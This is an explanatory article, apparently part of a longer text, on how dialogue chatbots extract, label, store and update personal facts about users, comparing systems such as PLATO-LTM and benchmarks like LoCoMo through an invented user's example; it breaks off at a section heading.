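# Persona memory in open-domain dialogue agents: how facts about speakers are extracted and how consistency with them fails

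## What persona memory is and what it has to do

An open-domain dialogue agent is a chatbot designed to talk about any subject, unlike one that only books flights or answers questions about a single product. Most now run on a large language model, a program that writes text by continuing its input. People talk to these chatbots about their work, families and plans over weeks or months, and expect them to remember what they were told days earlier.

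Persona memory is supposed to meet that expectation. It is a store of personal facts that the system keeps between conversations and consults when the chatbot replies. A personal fact is one statement about a speaker or someone the speaker knows personally, such as "I have two cats". A speaker's persona is the set of facts that describe that speaker, who may be the user or the chatbot.

### Why a chatbot needs stored facts

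A language model works from its training and the text in its current input. Sessions are continuous conversations separated by hours, days or weeks. When one ends, the model loses everything the user said unless the system adds it to the input of the next. The simplest way to do this is to include the whole history every time. This works much better than it used to, so anyone arguing for a separate store of facts has to show what that store adds.

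One reason an agent needs memory is that models limit the length of their input, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). When *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (Xu, Szlam and Weston, 2021) studied five-session chats averaging 1,614 tokens, leading chatbots cut their input off at 128. Some models now accept a million tokens, so the limit rarely matters for them, but it still matters for small, cheap models. *LeanMem* (2026) has no full-history result for the open model Qwen3-8B on one standard test because the histories, at about 115,000 tokens, did not fit.

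A better argument for persona memory is the cost of resending the full chat history with every new message. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) gives the example of a chat with 500 messages of 50 tokens each, or 25,000 tokens in total. A system that resends the history processes 50 tokens for the first message, 100 for the second, and so on, for a total of 50 × (1 + 2 + … + 500), or about 6.3 million. Doubling the number of messages would roughly quadruple that total. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reports that a memory of extracted facts became cheaper than using the full history after about ten interactions, although models that read the full history recalled more facts on most of the tests.

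Models can also miss details in a long input. Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that models found information near the beginning or end of a long text more reliably than information in the middle. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested models with either a history of about 115,000 tokens or only the sessions that contained the answer. GPT-4o scored 87.0% with the relevant sessions and 60.6% with the full history, and some smaller models lost half their accuracy or more. How much current models still have this problem depends on what they are asked to find. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports no dip in the middle, even with Claude's context window 97.5% full, but its questions were about drug measurements with unique identifiers, which are easier to locate than a remark about someone's sister.

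In the most recent comparison, *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on simulated users with histories of around 400,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4% overall when it read the full history and 49.4% when it read a written memory instead. Gemini-3.5-Flash did better with the memory, scoring 51.5% against 47.7% with the full history. For GPT-5.5, the memory needed about one-eightieth of the tokens. But when a user wanted to find something again from a vague description, GPT-5.5 succeeded 48.8% of the time with the full history and only 6.2% with the memory. On this evidence, a persona memory is mainly a way to get similar results with far fewer tokens, though it loses exact details.

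A transcript also contains everything the user ever said, including what is no longer true, so the model has to distinguish current facts from outdated ones every time it replies. Increasing the input length will not fix this.

### The running example

Mira is an invented user who talks to the same chatbot on three days in 2026.

- **3 March:** "I work nights at a bakery. My sister Ana is a nurse in Leeds. I'm flying to Lisbon next week."
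- **20 March:** "Lisbon was lovely. Ana has moved to York."
- **2 May:** "I start at a primary school on Monday. My neighbour Ana has a new puppy."

A good memory should hold the following after each session.

| | After 3 March | After 20 March | After 2 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira's work | Nights at a bakery | Nights at a bakery | Starts at a primary school on 4 May, role unknown; bakery job probably ending, unconfirmed |
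| Mira's travel | Flying to Lisbon in the week of 9 March | Went to Lisbon in March and liked it | Went to Lisbon in March and liked it |
| Ana, Mira's sister | Nurse; Leeds | Nurse, as of 3 March; York now, Leeds before | Nurse, as of 3 March; York now, Leeds before |
| Ana, Mira's neighbour | Nothing | Nothing | Has a new puppy |

Some of the difficulty comes from what Mira leaves out. She never says that she is going to teach, and a primary school also employs cooks and caretakers, or that she has left the bakery. She also doesn't say whether Ana changed jobs when she moved, so the memory keeps "nurse" with the date Mira said it.

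After 20 March, "Ana lives in Leeds" is a stale fact, one that was true until a newer fact replaced it. It does not contradict "Ana lives in York", because Ana lived in the two cities at different times. A contradiction is a pair of statements about the same person and the same time that cannot both be true.

### From a sentence to a reply

Persona memories are built in very different ways, but most do the same six jobs, and Mira's sentence about her sister goes through all six.

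**Extract.** The system picks out the parts of the conversation that state personal facts and ignores the rest. "My sister Ana is a nurse in Leeds" contains several: Mira has a sister, the sister's name is Ana, Ana is a nurse, and her city is Leeds. (Strictly, the sentence gives the city where Ana works. That she lives there is a guess, though a reasonable one.)

The system must then **label** each fact with its type, time, duration and referent so that later stages can use it. The type might be "job" or "relationship", and the time is past, present or future. Duration is how long the fact will stay useful, usually labelled short-term or long-term. The flight to Lisbon is short-term, and Ana's profession is long-term. The referent is the person the fact is about, who may differ from the person who stated it. Mira is speaking, but the referent of "nurse" is Ana, an acquaintance. "Acquaintance"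 here means anyone the speaker knows personally and talks about, including family. Filing "nurse" under Mira would be a misattribution.

To **store** a fact, the system records it with its labels and, ideally, its date. Designers have to decide whether to keep the original words as well. When Wu and colleagues replaced conversation text with extracted facts, accuracy fell because the facts left out details needed to answer some questions. The short, uniform facts did help with questions that drew on several sessions. Their best design kept each exchange in its original wording and used the extracted facts as extra index entries for finding it.

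**Update.** On 20 March the system has to connect "Ana has moved to York" with the fact about Leeds and change the record. It should also detect that the Lisbon plan is now a past event. On 2 May it has to leave the sister's record unchanged, because the puppy belongs to a different Ana.

**Retrieve.** Suppose Mira asks in June for ideas for a weekend at her sister's. The system searches the store for facts relevant to the request, usually by comparing a numerical representation of the request with one of each stored fact. The search should return the fact about York but need not return the one about the bakery.

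To reply, the system places the retrieved facts in the model's input as a memory block, and the model writes its answer. The answer can be wrong even when the facts in the block are correct. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o exactly the sessions it needed, and its accuracy still varied by up to ten percentage points depending on how the material was formatted and what instructions the model got for reading it.

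The same system has to maintain two personas, the user's and the chatbot's. The user's persona grows as the user talks, and the user is the authority on it. The chatbot's persona often starts from a character description written by a developer. It grows too, because when the chatbot tells Mira that it dislikes the sea, it adds a fact that it should stick to in May. Systems therefore need to record which speaker each fact belongs to, or the chatbot may describe the user's night shifts at the bakery as its own.

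### How the field got here

The first widely used dataset, PersonaChat, had no memory in this sense. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* because they found that chatbots lacked a consistent personality and explicit long-term memory. Online workers wrote 1,155 profiles of at least five short sentences each, such as "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming". Other workers paired up, each with a profile their partner couldn't see, and got to know each other in character, which produced 10,907 dialogues.

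Workers also rewrote the profiles to keep models from succeeding by matching words, so "I like basketball" might become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". But each profile stayed fixed, and conversations ended after six to eight turns per speaker. A model trained on PersonaChat learns to speak in character for a few minutes, but the data doesn't require it to remember anyone.

Multi-Session Chat, the dataset introduced in *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, extends PersonaChat dialogues into later conversations between the same speakers. Xu and colleagues, then at Facebook, used the PersonaChat dialogues as first sessions and had workers continue them for up to five sessions in total. The workers pretended that one to seven hours, or one to seven days, had passed since the previous session. Different workers often played the same role in different sessions, so between sessions another group summarised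 the important points about each speaker for them to read. These summaries in effect extended the original personas. Other researchers now often use them as a source of personal facts, though many are unusable as they stand.

The team also trained a model to write such summaries, adding a line to memory whenever a turn contained something new. Human raters chatted with the systems as if in a fifth session and judged that one version referred to their character's earlier topics in 33.8% of its responses, compared with 14.5% for BlenderBot, a leading chatbot of the time. The model could add lines to memory but not remove them, so given Mira's sessions, it would have kept both Leeds and York.

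*Long Time No See! Open-Domain Conversation with Long-Term Persona Memory* (Xu, Gou and colleagues, 2022) took the next step with a memory that the system could update. Its dataset, DuLeMon, contains 27,501 Chinese dialogues in which one worker played the chatbot and another the user. In 3,001 of them, the worker playing the chatbot already knew part of the user's persona, as if the two had met before, and had to use it. The paper's system, PLATO-LTM, kept separate memories for the user and the chatbot. It split each message into clauses at the punctuation, and a classifier decided whether each clause stated a personal fact. The system then compared each new fact with the most similar one in memory, replacing the old fact if the similarity score exceeded 0.95 and otherwise adding the new one. Before each reply, it retrieved up to five facts from each memory and marked them as the user's or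 the chatbot's.

Raters scored how consistent the replies were with earlier persona facts on a scale from 0 to 2. PLATO-LTM averaged 0.87, and the same model without the memory averaged 0.40. A version that stored every utterance without extracting facts averaged 0.49, so most of the gain came from choosing what to keep. The test covered only ten conversations of four sessions per system, with PLATO-LTM itself playing the user, and 0.87 out of 2 is not a high score. The replacement rule is also crude, because it checks whether two sentences are similar, not whether one has made the other false.

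Later systems have mostly elaborated on this design. *Entity-Memory Graph Retrieval Improves Evidence Coverage in Long-Conversation Question Answering* (2026) traces its development through MemoryBank, which lets memories fade with time, to Mem0, which extracts, consolidates and retrieves facts.

### The tests and the measures

Two question-answering tests dominate current work. One is LoCoMo, which Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. Language-model agents with personas and timelines of life events chatted over as many as 32 sessions, and human annotators then checked and edited the conversations. The usual version, described in *AMA* (2026), has ten conversations of about 16,600 tokens each and 1,540 questions, most of which can be answered from a single passage.

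Wu and colleagues' LongMemEval test has 500 questions about details scattered through a user's sessions with an assistant. Unrelated sessions pad each history to about 115,000 tokens in LongMemEval-S, or 1.5 million in the longer version. The questions test whether a system can recall a detail, combine information from several sessions, reason about dates, notice that a fact has changed, and decline to answer when the user never gave the information.

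Both are still standard, and *ContextFact* (2026), from November, uses only these two. But their scores need careful interpretation. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) explains that the 1,540 LoCoMo questions are what remains of 1,986 after researchers drop the adversarial ones. A blog post, *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026), found errors in the answers to 99 of the 1,540. It also found that the language model that marks responses accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong ones. If these findings are roughly right, a lead of two or three points on LoCoMo means very little.

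LongMemEval's automatic grader agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. But a LongMemEval-S history now fits within many models' context windows, so a system can do well without a separate memory. Every answer is also stated explicitly in the conversation, as *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out, so a high score is evidence that a system can recall facts about a person, but not that it understands them.

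One small example can cover the measures researchers use for the separate stages. Suppose a person reads 100 sentences and marks 20 as stating a personal fact. A program marks 25, including 15 of the person's 20.

- **Precision** is the share of the program's choices that are right: 15/25, or 0.60.
- **Recall** is the share of the real facts that the program found: 15/20, or 0.75.
- **F1** combines the two and is high only when both are: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67.
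- **Kappa** measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. The person and the program agree on 85 sentences, the 15 that both marked and the 70 that neither did. Two markers choosing at random, at the same rates, would agree 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 65% of the time. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that they covered: (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57.

PLATO-LTM's extractor had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.87 on 200 test items, so it rarely stored something that was not a personal fact and missed about one real fact in eight. For labels with several possible values, researchers often report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each value, which gives rare values as much weight as common ones. For retrieval, they use recall@k, the share of relevant items found in the first k results. PLATO-LTM's recall@5 was 0.83.

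When one answer is nearly always right, two annotators will often agree by chance, and kappa corrects for this. In *An Annotation Scheme and Classifier for Personal Facts in Dialogue* (Zaitsev, 2026), two people labeled the same 315 facts. They agreed 88.9% of the time on the referent and 91.4% of the time on whether the chatbot could usefully ask about the fact later. But most facts invite no later question, and the published figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement on that label, against 66% for the referent. Kappa is therefore lower for the follow-up question (0.530) than for the referent (0.677), although raw agreement was higher.

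## Extracting personal facts from conversation

Extraction determines what enters the memory and how it is worded. Unless the system also keeps the conversation, later stages cannot recover anything that extraction leaves out.

### Sentences, triples and records

On 2 May Mira told the chatbot, "I start at a primary school on Monday." The chatbot could store this in memory as a sentence, a triple, or a record with added fields.

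| Format | What the memory holds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Mira starts at a primary school on Monday 4 May 2026. | When she mentioned it; any label that a program could sort by |
| Triple | (Mira, employed_by, primary school) | The start date; the fact that she has not started yet; when she mentioned it |
| Record | Subject: Mira. Relation: starts at. Object: a primary school. Event date: 4 May 2026. Tense: future. Negated: no. Certainty: high. Source: Mira, 2 May 2026, first sentence. | Her exact words, and anything that has no field |

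A language model can easily write and read the sentence, but an ordinary program has more trouble with it because nothing marks it as a fact about work that might affect the bakery entry.

A triple consists of a subject, a relation and an object. The format comes from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store information as named links between things. Triples are easy to compare. If two of them have Ana as the subject and "lives_in" as the relation but name different cities, a program can detect the difference without understanding English. However, the relations usually come from a fixed list, and the closest one may not fit. "Employed_by" would record Mira's future job as a present one. It would also record her as an employee, which she didn't say, and she could be starting as a volunteer. The sentence can leave unspecified whether she is an employee or a volunteer.

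A record of a personal fact can include fields for information that the triple leaves out. In *Extracting Triples from Dialogues for Conversational Social Agents*, Vossen, Báez Santamaría and colleagues (2024) give each triple a polarity (1 if the speaker affirms it, −1 if the speaker denies it), a certainty from 0 to 1, and a sentiment from −1 to 1. For example, "Bob might be from England" becomes (Bob, be-from, England) with polarity 1, certainty 0.5 and sentiment 0.

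A memory entry can also combine a sentence with fields. *Learning User-Aware Recall* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory in which each entry is a short statement labelled with its speaker, its tense, the turns it came from, whether it is objective or subjective, and whether it is certain or speculative. The last label separates confirmed facts from plans and hypotheticals, so it can miss how settled a plan is. Mira's start date is settled, but it would probably get the same label as "I might move to Spain one day".

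These fields help a little. The system adds 0.05 to a stored fact's search score for each field (tense, subjectivity or certainty) that matches the question. When Jiang and colleagues removed this feature and tested the system on LoCoMo, the overall F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 43.20 to 41.23. On questions about time, it fell from 52.50 to 47.62.

### Picking out clauses and writing notes

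PLATO-LTM, the system built with the DuLeMon dataset, uses the simplest kind of extractor. Its classifier picks out clauses, and the system stores them exactly as the speaker wrote them.

To train the classifier, Xu and colleagues at Baidu had people label 6,000 utterances and trained five models on them. The five models then labelled another 1.4 million utterances, and an utterance counted as persona information if at least two models marked it. The team retrained all five on this larger set and kept the best. Retraining added little to what the models had learned from the first 6,000 labels. On the 200 test items, accuracy rose from 0.91 to 0.92, a difference of about two items, while recall rose by 0.03 and precision fell by 0.01.

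The classifier's main weakness is that it processes each clause separately. Suppose the chatbot asks whether Ana still lives in Leeds and Mira answers, "No, York now." The classifier would receive "No" and "York now", neither of which is useful in memory without the question. It would also store "She's a nurse" without replacing "She" with a name.

The summariser that Xu and colleagues at Facebook trained for Multi-Session Chat writes new lines instead. It reads the earlier turns as well as the latest one, so it has the context to interpret a reply like "No, York now".

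The model tended to write too few notes. Human annotators had written nothing for 42% of turns, but a model trained on all their annotations wrote nothing for 61.8%, since "no summary" was by far the most common answer. Keeping only a quarter of the empty examples in the training data lowered the model's rate to 41.4%, close to the human rate, and keeping only 5% lowered it to 29.1%.

That last model took more notes than people did, and its notes were also the most useful. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a person's actual reply better. For the opening messages of fifth sessions, perplexity was 7.81 with notes from the summariser that wrote the most and 8.25 with notes from the one that wrote the least. Over five short sessions, missing a fact apparently did more harm than recording a trivial one, but that could change in a memory that grows for a year.

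### Learning to produce triples

Wu, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Getting To Know You*, wanted to extract triples from casual conversation, but no dataset paired utterances with triples for this purpose, so they made one by combining two others. PersonaChat had the conversations, and Dialogue NLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, had a triple for each persona sentence. They trained a model to judge whether an utterance implied a persona sentence, and if it did, they gave the utterance that sentence's triple. For example, "I prefer basketball; team sports are fun" implies "I like playing basketball", so they labeled it (I, like_sports, basketball).

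The paper's extractor works in two steps. A classifier first chooses which of 61 relations the utterance expresses, if any, and a second component then writes the subject and object of each. In one of the paper's examples, a user mentions taking a son to church every Sunday in a Ford. The classifier should choose three relations (has_children, like_goto and have_vehicle), so the second component would run three times.

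The extractor reached an F1 of 28.68%, counting only exact matches. When it was given the correct relations, F1 rose to 46.03%, so choosing the wrong relation caused a large part of the failure. Human judges thought that only 79.8% of the labels followed from the utterance, so about a fifth of the training data was probably wrong. The judges accepted 67.11% of the extractor's triples, compared with 52.01% for the best alternative. This acceptance rate is a fairer measure of the extractor's quality than F1, but it doesn't account for facts the extractor missed.

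In one error, "Lol, I like classic cars!" became (I, like_music, classic rock). The classifier picked the music relation because its training data contained so many remarks about classical music, and the second component then filled in something musical. In another, "Tired from too many parties" became (I, like_activity, partying), which is more worrying for a persona memory. Anyone checking the memory would notice that the speaker never mentioned classic rock, but a liking for parties looks like an ordinary fact.

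*Extracting and Inferring Personal Attributes from Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates facts that a sentence states from facts that a reader has to infer. It splits the utterances and hand-written triples in Dialogue NLI into an extraction task, where the triple's subject and object both appear in the sentence, and an inference task, where at least one is missing. For example, "I work as a receptionist in my day job" belongs to the extraction task and gives (I, has_profession, receptionist). "I am in the 99th height percentile" belongs to the inference task because it gives (I, physical_attribute, tall) without containing the word "tall".

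The split produced 28,333 extraction examples and 30,438 inference examples, so slightly more than half of the triples contained a word that the speaker had not used. Many of these only change the wording, such as "swimming" to "swim". Others require knowledge of the world. For example, one speaker's ultimate goal was "calling a ball game", and the expected triple was (I, want_job, umpire).

The team's system, GenRe, used a small language model to propose ten triples and a second model to choose among them. The first model could use only 39 relations. For stated facts, it could take objects only from the words of the sentence. For inferred facts, it could use only objects that had appeared with the same relation in training. This restriction kept it from producing "dog" as a physical attribute, but also from producing almost a quarter of the correct answers. GenRe's F1 was 59.2 on stated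 facts and 39.2 on inferred ones. Without the vocabulary limits, the scores fell to 46.2 and 31.4.

Even on stated facts, GenRe often confused related meanings. Of 274 statements about a speaker's profession, it assigned 30 to "employed by" and 17 to "want_job". The second mistake would record a nurse as someone who wants to be a nurse. Some of the outputs counted as errors may be correct, though, because the annotators wrote only one triple per sentence even when several were correct.

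Two features of the data limit its use for studying persona memory. The subject is "I" in 93.3% of the examples, so the scores reveal little about how well a system extracts facts about other people, such as a speaker's sister. The team also removed numbers from the objects, turning "11 dogs" into "dogs", because quantity did not matter for their study, though it can matter when an agent has to remember facts about a speaker.

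### Negation and answers that depend on the question

People rarely repeat a question when they answer it, an omission linguists call ellipsis. In one example from Vossen and colleagues, one speaker asks, "do you have kids?" and the other replies, "No, I sadly do not." The resulting triple is (speaker1, have, kids), with polarity −1 and sentiment −1. Because "kids" appears only in the question, a program that processes only the answer cannot recover the fact.

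Later stages must keep each triple's polarity, which marks whether the fact is affirmed or negated. If a stage reads only the subject, relation and object, the chatbot will treat a speaker who has no children as having them. Storing the fact as a sentence, such as "Speaker 1 has no children", avoids the problem because the negation is part of the text.

Some denials are indirect. Asked about watching a new drama that evening, one speaker says there is no time to start a new series. The annotation is (speaker1, watch, new_drama) with polarity −1 and certainty 0.8, but sentiment +1, because the speaker would presumably like to see it. Another speaker, asked about wanting to live in New York, answers that the city is too busy and loud. This probably means no, so the certainty is only 0.5. Storing that answer as "does not want to live in New York", without the certainty value, would treat a guess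 as something the speaker said.

To test extraction under these conditions, the researchers marked triples in three-turn fragments from PersonaChat and two other datasets, and wrote several sets of simple one-turn examples. On 88 single statements, the best system, a hand-written grammar, produced a completely correct triple 51.14% of the time. The researchers treat this score as an upper limit because they had tuned the grammar for this test. A trained model scored 45.45% on the single statements and 3.29% on the three-turn fragments. On the fragments, it scored 1.98% where the answer depended on ellipsis and 1.28% where it had to work out what a pronoun or a phrase such as "the city" referred to.

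The 3% score understates how well the model did, because a triple counted only if its subject, relation and object were all correct. It identified the subject correctly in 68.24% of cases, though this often only required mapping "I" and "you" to the right speakers. It identified the object in 25.97% and the relation in 17.87%. Relations are hard to score because the same one can be worded in many ways. None of the six systems produced a complete triple that matched the expected one on 34 one-turn statements about family and friends. In a pilot, human annotators did not fully agree with one another either, and their average F1 on whole triples was 0.773.

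These results are also weak evidence of what language models can do now. The only generative model in the study, Llama 3.2, scored 12.5% on the single statements with an untuned prompt, and the team did not test it on the longer fragments. The difficulties the study identified still apply. An extractor has to see the question as well as the answer, and it needs a way to record a denial or a doubt.

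Newer prompts give the model a whole session at once. In Jiang and colleagues' format, the source field can list several turns, so an entry about Ana's move could cite both the chatbot's question and Mira's reply. Someone checking the entry could then see why "No, York now" meant that Ana had left Leeds.

### Instructions for language models

Once general language models could follow instructions, researchers no longer had to train an extractor. Cha et al. (2025), in *Generating, retrieving persona and generating responses for long-term open-domain dialogue*, gave Llama 2 a conversation and one worked example, and asked for facts in the form "subject is related with object". The model could replace "is related with" with any suitable verb, so the facts were still triples but weren't limited to a fixed list of relations. The input limit of 1,024 tokens left no room for a second example, and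 the team had to delete stray words such as "thanks" from the output. Replies based on these facts shared about 0.6% to 1% more words with human replies than the baseline models' replies did.

More recent prompts contain rules that seem designed to prevent past mistakes. *SGMem* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prompts for every explicit personal fact about the user as a standalone sentence, with no pronouns and no guesses. The prompt in *Learning User-Aware Recall* requires one fact per entry, the exact words of the dialogue, absolute dates and the correct speaker. Neither team tested the effect of removing individual rules, so the value of each rule has to be judged mostly by reasoning.

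Memory is easier to update when each entry holds one fact. If a single entry says "Ana is a nurse in Leeds" and she moves to York, the system must rewrite the entry without losing her profession, or delete it and lose both facts. But splitting facts into separate entries loses the connections between them, and a question that draws on several facts then needs several successful searches. Jiang and colleagues address this by grouping similar entries and having a model write a summary of each group, while keeping the originals. When they removed the summaries, F1 on LoCoMo fell from 43.20 to 37.63, a much bigger drop than when they removed the tense and certainty fields.

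"She has moved to York" is useless a month later if nobody knows who "she" is. *SGMem* prompts the model to write "The user" for the person speaking and to name everyone else. The model may choose the wrong name, which is harder to notice than an unresolved pronoun because "Ana has moved to York" looks complete even if the speaker meant someone else. The right name may not be enough either. Mira knows two people called Ana, so "Mira's sister Ana" is safer.

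A relative date such as "next week" can mislead when a stored fact is read later. Mira said on 3 March that she was flying to Lisbon "next week", but if that sentence is read unconverted in June, it puts the flight in the wrong month. The prompt in *Learning User-Aware Recall* therefore tells the model to work out the date from the time of the session. The *SGMem* prompt asks the model to preserve times but not to convert them. In a LoCoMo conversation on 9 July 2022, James said that he was leaving for Canada "the day after tomorrow evening". When one version of SGMem was later asked when James had left, it could only narrow the date to between 9 and 20 July. Another version retrieved the original exchange and worked out 11 July.

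Converting relative dates to calendar dates can also add false precision. If a speaker says "next week" and the extractor records "10 March", it has added a day the speaker didn't specify. The entry should be "the week of 9 March", stored with the date of the conversation so that someone can check the calculation.

Paraphrasing can easily lose small words. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant, "Please use type hints everywhere." A summary might record only a preference for type hints, dropping "everywhere". On a set of artificial conversations that tested such details, a memory made of summaries reproduced the exact answer 14.0% of the time, compared with 91.0% for retrieval of the original wording. Similarly, summarizing Mira's "I work nights at a bakery" as "Mira is a baker" would omit her night work and add a job title she didn't give.

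The rule to use the exact words of the dialogue conflicts with two of the others, because a model cannot follow it and also replace "she" with "Ana" or "next week" with a date. In practice, the model has to change only those parts or store the original sentence beside the edited one. Exact wording also takes more space, and colloquial phrasing may match a later search less well.

The rule against speculation is meant to stop an extractor from recording that someone tired of parties enjoys them, or that Mira is going to be a teacher. It also rules out some reasonable inferences, so a strict extractor would not record that a person in the 99th percentile for height is tall.

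This is less of a drawback with sentences than with triples. The memory can keep "is in the 99th height percentile", and the model that writes the reply can draw the conclusion when needed. The search may still miss the entry if the request mentions only "tall people", but missing such a fact seems better than storing a false one that the chatbot repeats for months.

### Extracted facts compared with the original text

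With a good enough prompt, a system can extract a tidy list of facts about Mira from a conversation. The evidence on whether that list works better than the conversation itself has shifted.

In a 2021 test by Xu and colleagues, the Multi-Session Chat model predicted replies slightly better from notes on earlier sessions than from the dialogue itself. On replies in fifth sessions, its perplexity was 9.08 with the earlier dialogue, 9.00 with the trained summariser's notes and 8.96 with human notes. But its input could hold only 1,024 tokens. By the fourth session, the researchers had to cut the input for 80% of replies when they used the dialogue, and never when they used the human notes. Part of the notes' advantage may have come from fitting within this limit, which matters much less with current models.

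The most careful recent comparison strongly supports the opposite conclusion. In it, An built one question-answering system and changed only what it stored. One version stored the original conversation in overlapping pieces of 512 characters. For the other, GPT-4o-mini read the conversation 40 turns at a time and extracted entries of eight types, including personal attributes, relationships and events, each with a short supporting quotation. Both versions used the same search, and GPT-4o wrote the answers.

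On the 699 LoCoMo questions in the main comparison, the percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| What the model could use | All questions | Combining several facts | Time | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 59.9 | 57.4 | 62.3 | 59.4 |
| Pieces of the original text | 43.9 | 35.5 | 50.2 | 47.9 |
| Original text and extracted entries | 42.5 | 35.8 | 48.3 | 42.7 |
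| Extracted entries only | 28.0 | 22.3 | 31.2 | 34.4 |

On LoCoMo, replacing the original text with extracted entries lowered the score by 15.9 points, with the largest loss on questions about time. The gap was wider on LongMemEval-S, where the original text scored 67.4% and the extracted entries 45.4%. The original text did better on every type of question that had an answer, including questions about facts that had changed, where extracted entries might be expected to help most. Some of LoCoMo's reference answers are wrong, but these errors affect both versions and could hardly produce a gap of this size.

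The gap remained when An tried a stronger extractor, so a weak extractor does not seem to explain it. The instructions included examples in the style of LoCoMo, which should have helped the extractor, but removing them made no real difference. Retrieving many more entries raised the system's score only from 28.0% to 29.2%.

Another test separated the effect of splitting the conversation into small units from the effect of extraction. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, the total gap was 16.3 points. Storing each sentence separately in its original words accounted for 6.6 points, and the other 9.7 came from what the extractor changed or left out.

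Extraction did well in one setting, artificial conversations where each planted fact matched one of the extractor's types. It reproduced 93.0% of the facts exactly. On questions that required two or three planted facts together, the system passed 81.0% with extracted facts and about 25% with the original text. But a simpler search over the original text reached 55.5%, so the result depends heavily on the search method, and An bases no claim about retrieval on it. The facts in these conversations were also stated one at a time in clean sentences, unlike the way Mira talks about her sister.

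In other experiments, however, extracted facts seem to help. Wu and colleagues tested several kinds of memory on LongMemEval with the open model Qwen2.5-32B. Retrieving five whole sessions gave 57.4% accuracy, while a system that used only facts scored 61.2%. Adding five extracted facts to the five sessions raised accuracy to 65.6%. On a sample of LoCoMo questions, the same addition raised accuracy from 34.0% to 47.8%.

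The difference may come from how the systems search. An's system collected 30 candidate passages and used a second model to choose the best 15. The simple systems in *SGMem* took the five closest matches with no second check. Short, clear facts are easier to match than rambling chat, so they should help more when the search is weak and may add little when it is stronger. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the earlier LongMemEval finding that extracted facts work well as index entries for the original text.

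PLATO-LTM's replies were much more consistent when it stored selected clauses than when it stored every utterance. This is only an apparent exception to An's results, which mainly show the risk of losing the original detail, because PLATO-LTM's extractor discarded clauses without personal facts and kept the rest word for word. The paper also cites EMem, a memory system that does well and whose entries stay close to the original wording and record their source turns.

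The results in *Learning User-Aware Recall* are compatible with this. Its entries use the speaker's exact words, and a version of the system without special training in rewording search queries scored 81.5% on LongMemEval-S, compared with 57.4% for Mem0. The comparison with raw text is less convincing because the 35.8% score for reading the full history comes from another paper and is far below GPT-4o's 60.6% in the original LongMemEval study. The system also adds summaries and a user profile, so its score cannot be credited to the wording of the entries alone.

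Cost also gives little reason to prefer one method over the other. In An's LoCoMo test, each question cost 65% more with the original text because the retrieved passages were longer. But more of the answers were right, so 1,000 correct answers cost $12.50 with the original text and $11.90 with the extracted entries. The clear disadvantage of the original text was that it made the system worse at declining to answer when the conversation did not contain the information. This is a real problem for a companion chatbot, because it can confidently claim to remember something the user never said.

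All of these tests mostly measure whether a system can find a detail. A persona memory also has to track which facts are current and whom they concern, and labelled entries are much easier to update than transcripts. On this evidence, the best design keeps both the entries and the transcripts, and links each entry to the words it came from. If the memory records that Mira starts at a primary school on 4 May and the chatbot is about to ask how she likes teaching, it can check her message and find that she never mentioned teaching.

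## Labelling facts by type, time, duration and person

Labels for type, time, duration and referent let an ordinary program filter and delete extracted entries without interpreting each sentence again.

Zaitsev found no dataset that classified personal facts in this way and published one in May 2026, along with its labelling rules and a small model trained to apply them. The results show how reliably people and programs can assign these labels and where the labels are unclear.

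### Seven labels for each fact

| Label | Values | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Preferences, characteristics, routine activities, experience, goals and plans, relationships, demographics, possessions | Grouping facts by subject, so that a request for a recommendation can draw on preferences |
| Time | Past, present, future | Separating a person's history from current circumstances and plans |
| Referent | Self, other | Keeping facts about acquaintances out of the speaker's own record |
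| Duration | Short-term, long-term | Deciding which facts can go once they have served their purpose |
| Validity | Valid, invalid | Keeping unusable text out of the memory |
| Reason for invalidity | No fact, opinion, insufficient context, unattributable, multiple facts | Deciding whether to discard the text or repair it |
| Follow-up | Yes, maybe, none | Choosing what the chatbot can ask about later |

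Some of the types are broader than their names. Characteristics include skills and roles, so "I am a doctor" is a characteristic. Routine activities include work and study, and possessions include pets. The relationship type is for facts about the tie itself, as in "My boss and I get along well".

The reason an entry is invalid matters because some invalid entries are worth saving. The system can discard "Hippos can be aggressive", which contains no personal fact, and "The movie is great", which is an opinion about something external. "I've never read that book" might become usable if the system looked back to find out which book. "I am 25 and I work at a factory" contains multiple facts, so the system can split it. "Speaker 1 does airplane work" is unattributable because it doesn't name the person it should be stored under.

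Duration and follow-up are separate labels, though plans tend to be both short-term and good to ask about. "I'm going to a concert tomorrow" is most useful the day after the concert, when the chatbot can ask how it went. A system that deleted short-term facts as soon as their date passed would lose the chance to ask.

Zaitsev did not test whether a chatbot with these labels gives better replies. Other systems offer encouraging but indirect evidence, such as the small gain from the fields in Jiang and colleagues' memory. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *HGP*, sorted memories into events, lasting facts and rules of behaviour, and kept a separate record of the user's current situation. A language model judged 65.1% of the system's LoCoMo answers correct, against 62.1% for the best competing system. However, each kind of memory also had its own storage structure, so the gain can't be attributed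 to the sorting alone.

### Two other schemes: PeaCoK and SPICE

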